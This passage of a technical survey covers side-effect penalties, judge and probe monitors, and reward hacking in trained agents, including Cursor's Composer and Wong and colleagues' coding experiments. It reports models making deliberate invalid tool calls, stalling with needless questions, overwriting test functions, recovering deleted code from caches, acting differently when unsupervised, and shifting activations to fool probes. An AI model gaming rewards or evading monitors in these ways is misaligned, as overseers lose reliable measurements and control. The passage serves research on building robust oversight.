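With a penalty weight of 0.1, the agent kept 98% of the reward with about half the side effects, and with a weight of 5 it stopped moving. These agents were trained and tested on the same eight levels. When every episode took place in a new level, one AUP setting still matched the unpenalised agent's reward but reduced side effects by only 22%.

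In a later sweep, Weights & Biases' *Tuning Safety Penalties in Reinforcement Learning*, agents on the pattern-creation task with random new cells got moderately high reward or few side effects, but not both. On a combined measure of reward, speed and side effects, they all scored below an agent that does nothing. This doesn't contradict the 2020 result, which compared AUP with a baseline that was easier to beat, an agent that had no penalty and did a lot of damage.

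When the task was to remove patterns, the penalty weight λ made little difference until about 0.35. Above that, task performance fell quickly and side effects fell only later, so over a range of weights the agent did the task poorly and still caused side effects. A developer who raises λ in small steps until side effects fall could therefore see task performance drop first. Navigation agents never reliably learned, at any weight, to walk through the robust yellow patterns instead of the fragile green ones.

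### Setting the weight by constraint or by slack

Choosing λ by trial and error means running a sweep like these for every new task. It may be easier to decide how much harm is tolerable and let λ adjust itself. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, use this update after each action:

λₜ₊₁ = λₜ + η × (lossₜ − α)

The loss is 1 if the action did harm and 0 if it did not, α is the tolerated rate of harm, and η sets the size of the adjustment. With α at 0.05 and η at 0.1, a harmful action raises the weight λ by 0.095 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.005, so λ holds steady when one action in twenty does harm. Overman and Bayati apply the rule while the agent is running, and λ affects which action it picks, but a developer can also apply the rule between batches of training.

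The long-run rate of harm provably stays at or below α if a harmless fallback action always exists and the losses are observed correctly. A fallible judge breaks the second condition. If the judge supplies the losses and flags 10% of harmless actions, even a perfectly behaved agent has a measured loss rate of 10%. With a target of 5%, λ then keeps rising until the agent takes only the fallback action. The target has to be higher than the judge's false-positive rate, which was about 76% for GPT-4o's side-effect verdicts in AgentRewardBench.

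Overman and Bayati compared the adjustable weight with AUP at a fixed λ of 0.2, in a grid where the agent has to avoid harming animals that are plentiful in summer and scarce in winter. In 70-step sample runs, the adjustable version did less harm than the fixed one in summer (61 against 88) and more in winter (55 against 19), when it also explored almost twice as many squares. Its total harm was slightly higher, but it was more cautious when animals were plentiful.

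The slack method works the other way round. It limits how much of the task the agent may sacrifice and minimises side effects within that limit. Saisubramanian and colleagues calculate the limit, δ, in three steps:

1. Find the best expected reward for the task when every action is allowed.
2. Disable all actions that cause side effects and find the best expected reward again.
3. Set δ to the difference.

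In the crate grid the two values are 45 and 43, so δ is 2. The planner may then choose any action whose expected task value is within (1 − γ)δ of the best available, where γ is the discount factor, and it picks the least harmful of these. Nobody has to decide how many minutes a rug is worth, because the method never adds the two objectives together.

If the second step has no solution, the side effects are unavoidable and the user has to choose δ. The experiments set δ to 15% of the expected task cost. The method uses this whole allowance even when the last part of it barely reduces side effects. It also requires the agent to know which actions cause side effects, which an agent in a new environment usually doesn't.

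### Learning the penalty from people

Saisubramanian and colleagues therefore had their agents learn the penalty from feedback, in simulated tasks such as pushing a box across a room without dirtying a rug. They compared four kinds of human feedback, which they simulated:

- Exact penalties for randomly chosen actions.
- Approval or disapproval of randomly chosen actions. A strict reviewer rejected every side effect and a lenient one only the severe ones.
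- Corrections, where the person watches the agent, stops it at a bad action and names a better one.
- Demonstrations of the whole task. The agent treated any difference from its own plan as a sign of a side effect.

A random forest, a standard statistical model, then extended the answers to situations that the feedback had not covered. Corrections needed the fewest examples. Exact penalties and strict approval greatly reduced side effects after 500 queries. Lenient approval did not remove the mild ones, and demonstrations did not always help, since they contain few examples of what to avoid. Strict approval did worse when some side effect was unavoidable because, like a judge that answers only yes or no, it treats a small stain and a ruined rug alike.

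All of this failed when the agent's description of the world left out the relevant feature. An agent that can't perceive the floor surface can't learn to avoid rugs, however much feedback it gets. The method also can't handle harm that comes from a sequence of actions rather than from any single one.

### Language models in the same grids

*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, June 2026) put language models into the AI Safety Gridworlds. The models received a list of moves and the grid as text, but no description of the goal. Each of the grids discussed here has a visible reward and a hidden one that reflects what the designer wanted.

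The study tested the crate grid only on models it had not trained. On average, their hidden reward was lower than their visible reward by between 6.4 points (GPT-5-mini) and 9.5 points (Qwen3-235B-Thinking). A crate in the corner lowers the hidden reward by 10 points, so even GPT-5-mini must have caused the side effect in roughly two-thirds of its runs or more. Çağatan and Zhao nevertheless do not consider the gap large.

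For training, they used GRPO on four other grids with Qwen2.5 models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, rewarding only the visible score. In Boat Race, the agent is meant to complete laps of a track and earns points for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction. Models of every size learned to step on and off a single tile instead. The 7B and 14B models earned about 22 visible points this way and almost no hidden ones, while completing laps would have earned about 50. Unlike the loops web agents get stuck in, this one raises the visible score. GPT-5-mini fell into it without this training, and continued even after noting in its reasoning that it had been going back and forth.

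In Absent Supervisor, a shortcut crosses a tile that costs 30 points, but the visible reward includes this cost only when a supervisor is present. According to Gallego's figures for the same grid, the shortcut earns 17 visible points with a supervisor and 47 without, while the safe detour always earns 41. If a supervisor is present half the time, an agent that always takes the shortcut averages 32. The 14B model, the largest tested, reached a visible reward of about 40 and a hidden reward of about 25. These numbers suggest that it took the detour in most supervised runs and the shortcut when the supervisor was away, although Çağatan and Zhao conclude that the models never discover the safe route. A judge that reads only some runs would create the same incentive if the agent could tell which ones.

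Çağatan and Zhao tried scoring individual steps, prompting the model to explore, showing it more of its own history and rewarding randomness in its output, but none of these remedies worked. GRPO can only reinforce behaviour that the agent tries.

Warnings in the prompt can overcome this problem because the model can reason about them. Gallego gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 a one-bit danger signal for each step and had it rewrite its own rules after every three attempts, without retraining. In the crate grid, its median result after three rounds was the safe detour, while a version that saw only the reward kept pushing the crate into the corner. But false alarms on just 10% of harmless steps brought the true reward back down to 35, which is what the straight push earns. Across all five grids, false alarms on half of the harmless steps lowered the average score by only 15%, so the average doesn't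 show how fragile the result was for side effects.

### What a judge adds and what it loses

AUP needs a simulator or a learned model to work out what would have happened if the agent had done nothing, and live websites don't provide one. A judge needs only the record of the run, and it can also read the user's request. If a user asks an agent to delete old files, AUP penalises the deletion as much as it would an accidental one, whereas a judge can see that the user wanted it. AUP can also penalise too little. Sending a form hardly changes what the agent can do next, so AUP would probably have assigned almost no penalty to the false tip to the Philadelphia police, but a judge could recognise that a made-up witness statement is harmful.

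In exchange, a developer who uses a judge gives up a fixed definition of harm. Under AUP, the same action in the same state always gets the same penalty, however the agent explains it. The formula can have flaws, as the vase on the belt shows, but a designer can reproduce such a flaw in a small grid and correct it permanently. A judge's decision about whether a change was necessary can vary with the prompt, the model and the agent's own account of what it did.

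Overman and Bayati combine the two approaches by keeping the form of the AUP penalty and replacing the auxiliary values with scores from several judges:

penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |qᵢ(s, a) − qᵢ(s, a₀)|

Here qᵢ is the score from judge i and a₀ is the cautious fallback action. If a judge gives every action the same low score, its bias cancels out. But the penalty also disappears if the agent's excuses lead a judge to score a harmful action about the same as the fallback.

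## Penalties and written corrections in a production coding agent: Cursor's Composer

In SafeLife, a heavy enough penalty made the agent stop moving. Composer, a commercial coding agent, learned less obvious ways of not acting when its developer, Cursor, trained it on users' reactions. Cursor makes a code editor that lets programmers hand work to an AI agent. SpaceX bought the company in August 2026 (Cursor, 2026). Bonifacic (2026) reports that the product was renamed Grok Build in November but kept its agent harness, the software that connects a model to its tools.

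### Training on users' reactions

Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, described the method in March 2026. Coding agents mostly learn in simulated environments, which reproduce a computer well but not the person giving the instructions. Cursor therefore adds training on real sessions, in a repeating cycle:

1. Software in the editor records how users respond to the current version of the model. One cycle collects billions of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write.
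2. Cursor's data pipeline turns the responses into rewards.
3. Training adjusts the model's weights.
4. Cursor runs the new version through its tests, including CursorBench, a private set of tasks drawn mostly from its own engineers' work.
5. If the results are good, users get the new version.

A cycle takes about five hours, which keeps the training data close to what the current model does. Training on data from an older version would increase the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps.

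Jackson and colleagues give no reward formula, but part of the reward depends on the edits the model makes. Their tests track whether an edit stays in the codebase and whether the user's next message expresses dissatisfaction. AI Engineer's *Recursive Model Improvement* (2026), an account of a talk by Cursor's Lee Robinson, reports that users can also rate responses and leave comments, which Cursor classifies to find weaknesses.

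Users thus do much of the judging. They can inspect the code instead of relying on the agent's explanation of it. But they react only to changes they notice, and when a user deletes a good edit after changing plans, the deletion wrongly suggests that the edit was bad.

Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 in an A/B test, which gives different versions to different users:

| Measure | Change |
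|---|---|
| Agent's edit stays in the codebase | +2.28% |
| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Latency (waiting time) | −10.3% |

Jackson and colleagues don't say how many users took part, or whether the first two changes are relative or in percentage points. Users will also keep a larger share of an agent's edits if it skips the risky ones, so the first figure is hard to interpret without the number of edits the agent made.

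### Broken tool calls

Cursor originally dropped runs from the training data if they contained an invalid tool call, such as a call to a tool that doesn't exist. Composer then learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because a dropped run could never earn a negative reward. Jackson and colleagues call this deliberate, but training can produce the pattern without the model planning it. Penalising a failed run on a hard task makes the valid calls that led to the failure less likely, and so makes invalid calls more likely.

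Suppose that success earns +1, failure earns −1 and a dropped run counts as 0. If the chance of failure is p, then

expected reward for trying = (1 − p) × 1 + p × (−1) = 1 − 2p

This is negative when p is above one half, so an agent that is more likely to fail than succeed gets a higher expected reward by opting out. On a task with a 70% chance of failure, the average reward is −0.4 for trying and 0 for a broken call.

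More generally, if success earns S and failure costs F, opting out pays when

p > S ÷ (S + F)

A heavier penalty for failure makes the problem worse. If S is 1 and F is 3, the agent does better by opting out of any task it fails more than a quarter of the time.

Cursor has also used this arithmetic on purpose. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, describes the training of Tab, a model that suggests the next edit while a programmer types. In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25 and making no suggestion earns 0, so the model does best to stay silent whenever the chance of acceptance is below 25%. The trained model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, users accepted roughly as many suggestions as before, and nearly all the missing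 ones were suggestions they would have rejected. Staying silent works for autocomplete, because the programmer just keeps typing, but not for an agent asked to fix a bug.

The one-half threshold assumes that the average reward is zero. Many training methods score a run by its distance from the average. A dropped run adds nothing to the update, so it counts as average. The agent then scores higher by opting out of any task that is harder than average. Opting out also raises the average of the remaining runs, so the next-hardest tasks fall below it.

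If five equally common kinds of task have failure rates of 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50%, the average is 30%, so the agent learns to opt out of the last two. The average of the rest is 20%, so it then learns to opt out of the 30% tasks, and this continues until only the easiest kind is left. Cursor has not reported the agent opting out to this extent. GRPO avoids the problem if the group average excludes dropped runs, because attempts at a hard task are then compared only with one another. But a live request normally gets a single response, so there is no group to compare that response with.

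Cursor fixed this by keeping the broken calls in the data as negative examples. If a broken call earns −1, as a failed attempt does, the agent does better by attempting the task whenever it has any chance of success. This works because software can recognise an invalid call with certainty and hardly anyone wants one.

The same danger applies to dropping runs that a judge has flagged for side effects. An agent with no other way to get a failing run dropped could cause a side effect. Without comparisons within each task, dropping flagged runs could therefore teach an agent to cause side effects on the tasks it expects to fail.

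### Clarifying questions instead of edits

Composer also learned to avoid bad scores in a way that looked more respectable, by asking the user clarifying questions to put off risky edits. Part of the reward came from its edits, so code it didn't write could not lower its score. This incentive never reversed, which Jackson and colleagues blame on a quirk in the reward function that they don't describe. Without intervention, the share of responses with edits would have fallen steeply. Cursor noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward function to stabilise editing, but has not published the change.

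Treating every question as a failure, as Cursor did with broken calls, would have been a mistake, because some requests really are ambiguous. If a question earns a reward of c, the agent does better by editing when 1 − 2p > c, or p < (1 − c) ÷ 2:

| Reward for asking | The agent edits if its chance of failure is below |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| −0.2 | 60% |
| −0.5 | 75% |
| −1 | 100% |

A reward for the whole conversation could separate an ambiguous request from a clear but difficult one, which no row of the table does. Suppose both requests have a 60% chance of failure, and the user's answer lowers it to 20% for the ambiguous request but leaves it at 60% for the difficult one. Asking adds 0.8 to the expected reward in the first case and nothing in the second, so a small penalty for each question would discourage only the useless ones.

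Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is harder to get away with when training on real users than in a simulation, where a model that cheats just gets a higher score. If the reward captures what users want, they write, then raising it must improve the model. The reward did not capture this in the case of the clarifying questions, and Cursor found the problem by watching the editing rate, which the reward evidently did not protect.

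### What an agent can do to avoid a side-effect penalty

A side-effect penalty creates the same opening, because an agent that does nothing causes no side effects. Suppose half of an agent's tasks are easy and half are hard. It succeeds on 60% of the easy ones and 20% of the hard ones, and a judge flags 30% of its runs on both. With a reward of 1 for success and a penalty of 1 for a flag, trying earns 0.3 on an easy task and −0.1 on a hard one, while asking a needless question earns 0. Training with these rewards favours giving up on the hard tasks:

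| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Runs flagged | 30% | 15% |
| Attempted runs flagged | 30% | 30% |
| Tasks completed | 40% | 30% |

The flags fall by half, but the agent is no more careful when it acts. The developer can detect this by dividing the number of flags by the number of attempted runs, as long as runs where the agent asks a needless question instead of acting don't count as attempts. A judge might even rate such a question as cautious.

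The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes an evaluation of "eager editing", which checks whether the model leaves code alone when a user has only asked a question. A weakness of this test is that a model that never edits would pass it perfectly. Cursor also tests how the model handles ambiguous prompts. AI Engineer reports that Cursor tests whether the model asks for clarification when it should and accepts decisions the user has already confirmed.

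### Penalties in simulated training

Cursor penalises some faults before the model reaches users. In Composer 2's simulated tasks, the reward included penalties for poor tool calls, such as creating to-do items and leaving them unfinished. The developers also watched for new habits and occasionally added rewards to counter them. At one point the model started writing long chains of reasoning in code comments, and at another it used only the terminal tool. The terminal habit may have been another case of avoidance, since an agent that uses one tool can't misuse the rest, but the report gives no cause.

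The training method resembles GRPO but does not divide by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Cursor removed this step because it greatly magnified small differences in behaviour when every attempt in a group was equally correct, as in the earlier example with four clean successes.

Cursor also kept runs that exceeded the maximum length. Some developers drop them, but the report cites an experiment in which dropping them made outputs grow too quickly. If they were dropped, an agent that looped until it hit the limit would have its run removed from the data instead of counted as a failure.

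To discourage wasted effort, Cursor subtracts a penalty that grows with length:

length penalty = ((1 + kx)^(1 − q) − 1) ÷ (k(1 − q))

Here x is a weighted total of tokens, tool calls and turns, and k and q set the shape of the curve. Each extra unit adds less to the penalty than the one before. With k at 1 and q at 0.5, values chosen only for illustration, going from 5 units to 15 adds 3.1, while going from 200 to 210 adds 0.7. The formula penalises loops without needing a judge to recognise them, but it is weakest late in long runs. Like discounting, it also penalises useful checking as much as repetition of the same length.

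### A written hint at the step that went wrong

Penalties added to the score for a whole run have a further weakness, which is that the score doesn't show which step was at fault. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, published in May 2026, describes a method that targets the step itself:

1. The model works through a task, and the ordinary reward scores the whole run.
2. Cursor selects a message in the run where the model could have done better.
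3. It inserts a short hint into the text that the model reads at that point.
4. The model with the hint acts as the teacher. Its probabilities for what to write next serve as the target.
5. The model without the hint is the student. Training moves its probabilities towards the teacher's for that message only, while the ordinary reward still applies to the whole run.

The name for this kind of training is self-distillation, because the teacher and the student are the same model with different information. In Cursor's example, the model calls a tool that isn't available, gets the error "Tool not found" and continues with hundreds of valid calls. The hint is a reminder that lists the available tools. With the list in view, the model gives the missing tool a lower probability and a valid replacement a higher one. Invented numbers show the size of the correction:

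| Next call | Student | Teacher | Change in the student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing tool | 0.60 | 0.05 | down |
| Suitable valid tool | 0.30 | 0.85 | up |
| Anything else | 0.10 | 0.10 | none |

The training loss is the KL divergence, a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. One common form is

loss = Σ teacher probability × log(teacher probability ÷ student probability)

In the example it equals 0.76, and it falls to zero once the student matches the teacher. The model then makes the better call without the reminder.

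The model would learn this lesson very slowly from a single score for the run, because the score applies equally to the invalid call and the hundreds of valid ones around it. Suppose the error lowers the chance of success by one percentage point, from about 50%. It would take roughly 5,000 runs with the error and 5,000 without it for the expected difference in success rate to equal its standard error, whereas a hint supplies the right direction from one run.

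A hint can also steer the model to a specific better action. A penalty only makes the bad action less likely, so the agent can replace it with broken calls or needless questions. For the agent that bought four extra products, the hint could remind it to remove everything except the charger before paying. Stopping at the first page instead would not match the teacher's probabilities.

Cursor reports using hints for tool calls, coding style and communication, but not for side effects. It has published no comparison of Composer 2.5 with and without hints. The missing tool is also an easy case, because the error message shows which step went wrong and why. An unwanted purchase produces a confirmation page that looks like success, so a judge would have to find the step that caused it and write the hint.

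Hints did not end reward hacking either. In some of Composer 2.5's training tasks, Cursor deleted a feature from a program and had the model rebuild it. In one case the model recovered a deleted function signature from a leftover cache, and in another it decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct an interface. Cursor found these workarounds with monitoring agents. AI Engineer reports that Cursor also derives smaller judge and reward models from Composer 2.5. These may well share some of the larger model's blind spots.

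### When a judge writes the diagnosis

Li, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *What and When to Distill*, tested written diagnoses from a judge as part of a method called SERL, short for selective environment-reweighted learning. The paper's subtitle describes the approach as selective hindsight distillation, where "hindsight" means that the teacher sees information from after the action, which the student can't have when it acts. The method is more cautious than Cursor's. The task reward decides whether training makes an action more or less likely, and the teacher mainly adjusts by how much:

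gap = log(teacher probability) − log(student probability)

weight = exp(sign of the advantage × gap), kept within fixed limits

If the teacher assigns an action half the probability that the student does, the action's weight before the limits apply is 2 in a failed run with a negative advantage and 0.5 in a successful run with a positive advantage. Training therefore discourages the action more after a failure and reinforces it less after a success. The limits keep the weight close to 1, and the teacher's influence fades over 50 training steps. A small additional term pulls the student's actions directly towards the teacher's.

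The main version of SERL has no judge. Its teacher sees the environment's immediate response to each action, such as an error message. In a separate test, a judge read the run and wrote a short diagnosis for the teacher, stating whether the run had succeeded, what went right or wrong and what the most useful lesson was. The agent was Qwen2.5-7B. It did household tasks in a text-based simulation called ALFWorld and bought products in a simulated shop called WebShop:

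| Training | ALFWorld success | WebShop success |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO alone | 75.3% | 64.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B as the judge | 76.4% | 69.2% |
| Kimi K2.6 as the judge | 86.7% | 78.1% |
| Kimi K2.6, also shown a successful run | 89.4% | 81.8% |
| Environment's response, no judge | 90.0% | 80.1% |

A judge of the same size as the agent added about one percentage point on ALFWorld and five on WebShop. Using Kimi K2.6, a much larger model, as the judge added 11 and 14 points. Li and colleagues think part of the gap on WebShop came from the smaller judge's context window, which could cut off long runs. Even the larger judge at best matched the environment's own responses unless it was also given a successful run. For side effects, a judge would probably be more useful than the environment's responses, because the environment seldom returns an error after an unwanted change.

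SERL protects training from a bad judge by limiting the judge's influence, which also limits what a good judge can correct. If a successful run includes an unwanted purchase, the run's advantage is usually positive, so the reweighted reward still reinforces the purchase, though slightly less. The small distillation term might not be enough to reverse that. A developer would also need to add a side-effect penalty to the reward, which would again expose training to the judge's false alarms. Relying entirely on the teacher is risky too. SDPO, which trained only on the teacher's probabilities, scored 33.3% on ALFWorld and 0% on WebShop in the same experiments.

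Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Turn Agent Self-Distillation with Compressed Hindsight*, got better results without an ordinary reward term, by giving the teacher a separate diagnosis for each turn. By default the agent's own model writes the diagnoses after reading the whole run. In one example, the agent made up a customer's identity details, looked them up and got back only the message that the user was not found. A teacher that saw just this message concentrated the training signal on the made-up details, while a teacher with the diagnosis moved it to the agent's choice of tool, which was the underlying mistake. Liu and colleagues also used the same diagnoses in two other ways, which allows a direct comparison of a written correction with a number. The results are for Qwen3-4B on simulated customer service for a shop:

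| Training | Success | Average turns |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.2% | 10.5 |
| Imitate the corrected action in the diagnosis | 29.1% | 11.2 |
| Turn the diagnosis into one reward per turn | 31.4% | 12.6 |
| GRPO, no diagnoses | 33.2% | 13.4 |
| Give the diagnosis to the teacher | 34.9% | 9.6 |

About a third of the diagnoses were wrong or empty. When the agent imitated the corrected actions, it also copied corrections based on wrong diagnoses. A teacher that reads a wrong diagnosis may still give sensible probabilities, and the damage is limited to one turn. The full method needed one attempt per task, compared with eight for GRPO, and about half the computing time. It also shortened the agent's runs, while GRPO lengthened them, although with a 30-billion-parameter model the two methods produced runs of almost equal length. The imitation and per-turn reward figures come from single training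 runs, so the order of the lower rows is less certain than the gap between the first and last rows.

Giving the teacher more information didn't always help. When Liu and colleagues gave it a complete successful run of the same task, the success rate fell to 22.5%, below the untrained model's, because the teacher favoured actions that matched the demonstration even where they didn't fit the student's situation. A successful run did help in SERL, where the task reward still determined the direction of training.

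The wording of a correction also matters. In experiments on step-by-step reasoning, *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation* (2026) found that quoting the student's mistake word for word made the teacher more likely to repeat it, even when a correction immediately followed. The version that worked repeated the student's solution up to the mistake, then gave the correct step. A hint about a side effect should probably also name the right action without quoting the wrong one.

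A judge that must always criticise something will also invent faults in clean runs. *Distill Until Divergence* (2026) avoids this by letting its judge name no step when it can't confidently identify an error that decided the outcome and that the agent never recovered from. *HINT-SD* (2026) comes close to Cursor's method, with short written corrections at selected steps. But both look for such errors only in failed runs, so neither would correct an agent that completed its task but caused side effects, such as the one that bought the right charger and four other things.

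## Training against a judge's penalty: the reward-hacking experiments of 2025 and 2026

Cursor could safely penalise Composer's broken tool calls because software can identify an invalid call with certainty. A judge can make mistakes, so its penalty may improve the model's behaviour or only teach the model to avoid being flagged. Most of the evidence on which of these happens comes from experiments on reward hacking in coding models, where hidden tests show whether the model really solved the problem.

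Baker and colleagues at OpenAI published the best-known early result in March 2025. They penalised a model during training when a judge that read its reasoning found signs of cheating. Such a penalty can remove the visible evidence of cheating faster than the cheating itself, according to Zhou and Tao's summary of the result in *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* (2026). Baker and colleagues warned developers about penalties but did not explain which kinds fail or why. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) give the most thorough answer so far in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, based on 670 training runs.

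### A coding task with a loophole

Wong and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on 992 programming problems. At the start, about 20% of its attempts were correct. An attempt earned 3.0 for passing all the tests and 0.5 for code that compiled. A response could also replace the function that ran the tests and pass without solving the problem, which earned the same 3.5 as a real solution. Nothing in the prompt or in earlier training encouraged the model to cheat.

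The model trained with GRPO for 400 steps, making 16 attempts at each of 16 problems per step. Wong and colleagues ran every setup ten times with different random seeds, which mainly changed the order of the problems. They counted a run as hacking if hacks came to outnumber correct answers, or if the share of correct answers fell below half the untrained model's.

The judge was Qwen3 235B, a much larger model, which answered without reasoning first. Its prompt described the task and reward hacking in general but did not mention the loophole. It scored each response from 0 to 10, and the researchers set the cutoff so that the judge would flag about 5% of honest responses. Other runs replaced the judge with a probe, a small classifier applied to the model's internal activations instead of its text and trained on examples of deception in unrelated settings. Each flag subtracted 3.0 from the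 reward, the same amount that a correct solution added.

### Most runs still hacked

The model hacked the reward in all ten runs without a penalty, and in most runs with a penalty from the judge or the probe. Models trained against the judge solved 12.7% of the test problems, only slightly more than the untrained model and far fewer than a model trained without the loophole. Models trained against the probe solved slightly fewer than the untrained model.

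Before training, the judge looked adequate, with 86% accuracy, 67% recall and a 3.5% false-positive rate on a set of labelled responses. During training, its accuracy fell by 43% in the three runs that Wong and colleagues checked, because the models learned to produce outputs that it scored too leniently. Three other judges that were not used in training also lost between 30% and 34% of their accuracy on these outputs, so requiring several judges to agree would have helped less than one might hope.

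Training against the probe failed in two stages. The model first learned kinds of hacks that the probe had missed from the beginning. Later, its internal activations shifted so that the probe gave lower scores to the same text. This shift could in principle make other tools that read activations less reliable, and nobody would notice it by reading the responses. In one run with a very sensitive probe, the model never took up hacking, but the probe's recall on a fixed set of known hacks still fell from 89% to 48%.

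### Random errors and patterned errors

Wong and colleagues built simulated judges to separate the effect of a judge's accuracy from that of mistakes the model could exploit. They randomly flipped some of the true labels to give accuracies of 90%, 70% and 50%. The simulated judges at 90% and 70% reduced hacking and preserved what the model learned at least as well as the real judge and probe, even where the real ones had been more accurate before training.

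A simulated judge has the same chance of catching every hack, however the model writes it. The recall of a real judge is an average over hacks that it catches easily and hacks that it hardly ever catches. Suppose a judge catches 94% of ordinary hacks but only 14% of a rare kind that makes up 5% of the total. Its recall is 90%, the same as that of the best simulated judge. With a penalty of 3.0, the two kinds earn on average

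ordinary hack: 3.5 − 0.94 × 3.0 = 0.68

rare hack: 3.5 − 0.14 × 3.0 = 3.08

Training makes the rare kind of hack more common, and the judge's recall falls towards 14%. If the judge's errors are random, no kind of hack is more likely to escape it than another, so recall stays at 90% throughout training.

A developer can partly predict which weakness training will find. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, trained a small model on maths problems with a judge's verdict on each answer as the only reward. They studied 14 kinds of worthless answer that judges sometimes accept, and calculated for each

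exposure = how often the model produces it × how often the judge accepts it

An untrained model produced answers that could exploit a judge only 19 times in 174,760 responses, so the researchers first planted such answers in the model's training data at different rates. Models then exploited a judge in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, the first kind of answer to take hold was the one with the highest exposure, but the judge accepted that kind most readily in only six. A serious weakness in a judge may therefore do no harm if the model hardly ever produces answers that exploit it.

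Lyu and colleagues also blocked one kind of answer with a fixed rule, as a developer might after discovering a weakness. In all four runs where they did this, the model exploited a different kind instead, and their calculation had correctly predicted which kind in three of them. The calculation predicts only the first exploit, though. In several runs, the model later shifted to another kind of answer that the judge accepted more often.

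### Why a 90%-accurate judge can still fail

Wong and colleagues compare what hacking and honest attempts earn on average under a simulated judge with 90% accuracy. The judge catches nine hacks in ten, which leaves them with only the 0.5 for compiling:

hacking: 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8

An honest attempt earns 0.5 for compiling and 3.0 if it succeeds, which it does about 35% of the time by the stage of training at which hacking usually spreads. The judge wrongly flags one honest attempt in ten:

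trying: 0.5 + 0.35 × 3.0 − 0.1 × 3.0 = 1.25

Trying pays better, so training should favour it. But GRPO compares attempts at the same problem, and the 35% is an average over easy and hard problems. The comparison comes out differently when the chance of success varies:

| Chance of solving the problem | Average reward for trying | Average reward for hacking |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 10% | 0.50 | 0.80 |
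| 20% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 35% | 1.25 | 0.80 |
| 50% | 1.70 | 0.80 |

Hacking still yields more reward than an honest attempt on any problem that the model solves less than 20% of the time. The model's average solve rate at the start of training was 20%. A penalty of 4.0 would remove the incentive, because hacking would then yield −0.10, while an honest attempt with no chance of success would yield 0.10. But it would also take more reward away from every honest attempt that the judge flags by mistake.

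The same arithmetic shows that the real judge was too weak even before any model had learned to get past it. With its recall of 67% and false-positive rate of 3.5%, hacking earned about 1.48 and trying about 1.45. With the simulated judge at 70% accuracy, hacking earns 1.40 and trying 0.65, so hacking should win easily. The simulated judge matched the real ones, but this is more a sign of how badly they did than a reason to use judges with 70% accuracy.

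As with side effects, hacking lowers the model's expected reward when the effective penalty exceeds the gain from hacking, which here is 3.0 × (1 − the chance of solving the problem). Wong and colleagues tested three ways a developer can meet this condition: a larger penalty, a better judge and easier problems.

### How far the judge should dominate the reward

A larger penalty also gives the judge more say in what the model learns. Wong and colleagues measure this with what they call monitor reward dominance, or judge dominance in the terms used here. They average it over the first 20 steps, before hacking spreads:

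judge dominance = size of the judge's penalty ÷ (compiling reward + correctness reward)

For example, if all attempts compile and 20% succeed, the ordinary reward averages 1.1. If a judge deducts 3.0 for each flagged attempt and flags 5% of attempts, the average penalty is 0.15 and the dominance is about 0.14. If it flags 60%, the average penalty is 1.8 and the dominance is about 1.6. The model can then gain more reward by avoiding flags than by solving problems.

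The researchers varied the dominance by changing the cutoff for a flag, the size of the penalty and the way they applied the verdict:

| Use of the verdict | What happens to a response | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional penalty | It loses points in proportion to its score, so nearly every response loses something | Strongest effect on hacking, but up to 40% of runs degenerated at the highest weight |
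| Thresholded penalty | It loses a fixed amount if its score is above the cutoff | Most runs hacked at the normal weight |
| Screening | It drops out of training if its score is above the cutoff | Hacking continued, though the activations did not shift to lower the probe's score |

Across setups, higher dominance correlated with fewer hacking runs (−0.65) and, much more weakly, with larger shifts in the activations that the probe read (−0.24). Both results come mainly from the probes, because the LLM judge flagged too few responses for its dominance to rise above 0.15.

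The penalties were 0.5, 1 and 2 times the reward for a correct answer. In tests before training, the probe had a recall of 51% and a false-positive rate of 9.6% on this task. With those figures and a 35% chance of success, the thresholded penalty gives these averages:

| Weight | Penalty | Hacking | Trying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.74 | 1.41 |
| 1 | 3.0 | 1.97 | 1.26 |
| 2 | 6.0 | 0.44 | 0.97 |

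Only the largest penalty makes hacking the worse choice, which fits the finding that light penalties did nothing to prevent hacking. Under light penalties, the model didn't need to evade the probe, because hacking still earned more reward on average despite the occasional penalty.

Lowering the probe's cutoff also reduced hacking. At its most sensitive setting, the probe caught 88% of hacks but also flagged 40% of honest responses. By the arithmetic above, hacking should still have earned more reward than answering honestly, at 0.86 against 0.36. It probably spread less because hacks are rare at first and training can reinforce only those that earn a reward. Raising recall from 51% to 88% cuts the share of hacks that go undetected from 49% to 12%, so the model gets about a quarter as many rewarded examples to learn from. In Lyu and colleagues' main runs, the winning answers had each collected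 between 234 and 804 rewards before they took hold.

Too strong a penalty caused a different failure. When Wong and colleagues combined a proportional penalty with a weight of 2, the model in 40% of runs ended up giving only incorrect answers, most of which no longer attempted the problem. For example, an honest but wrong attempt that the probe scores at 0.4 out of 1 earns 0.5 − 0.4 × 6.0 = −1.9, while a response that makes no attempt and scores 0.03 earns 0.32. If all 16 responses to a hard problem are wrong, GRPO reinforces the one that made no attempt. The SafeLife agent stopped moving under a heavy penalty for much the same reason. This failure was rare overall, occurring in 12 of the 670 runs, two of which used a different reward for correct answers.

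### Why perfect screening still failed

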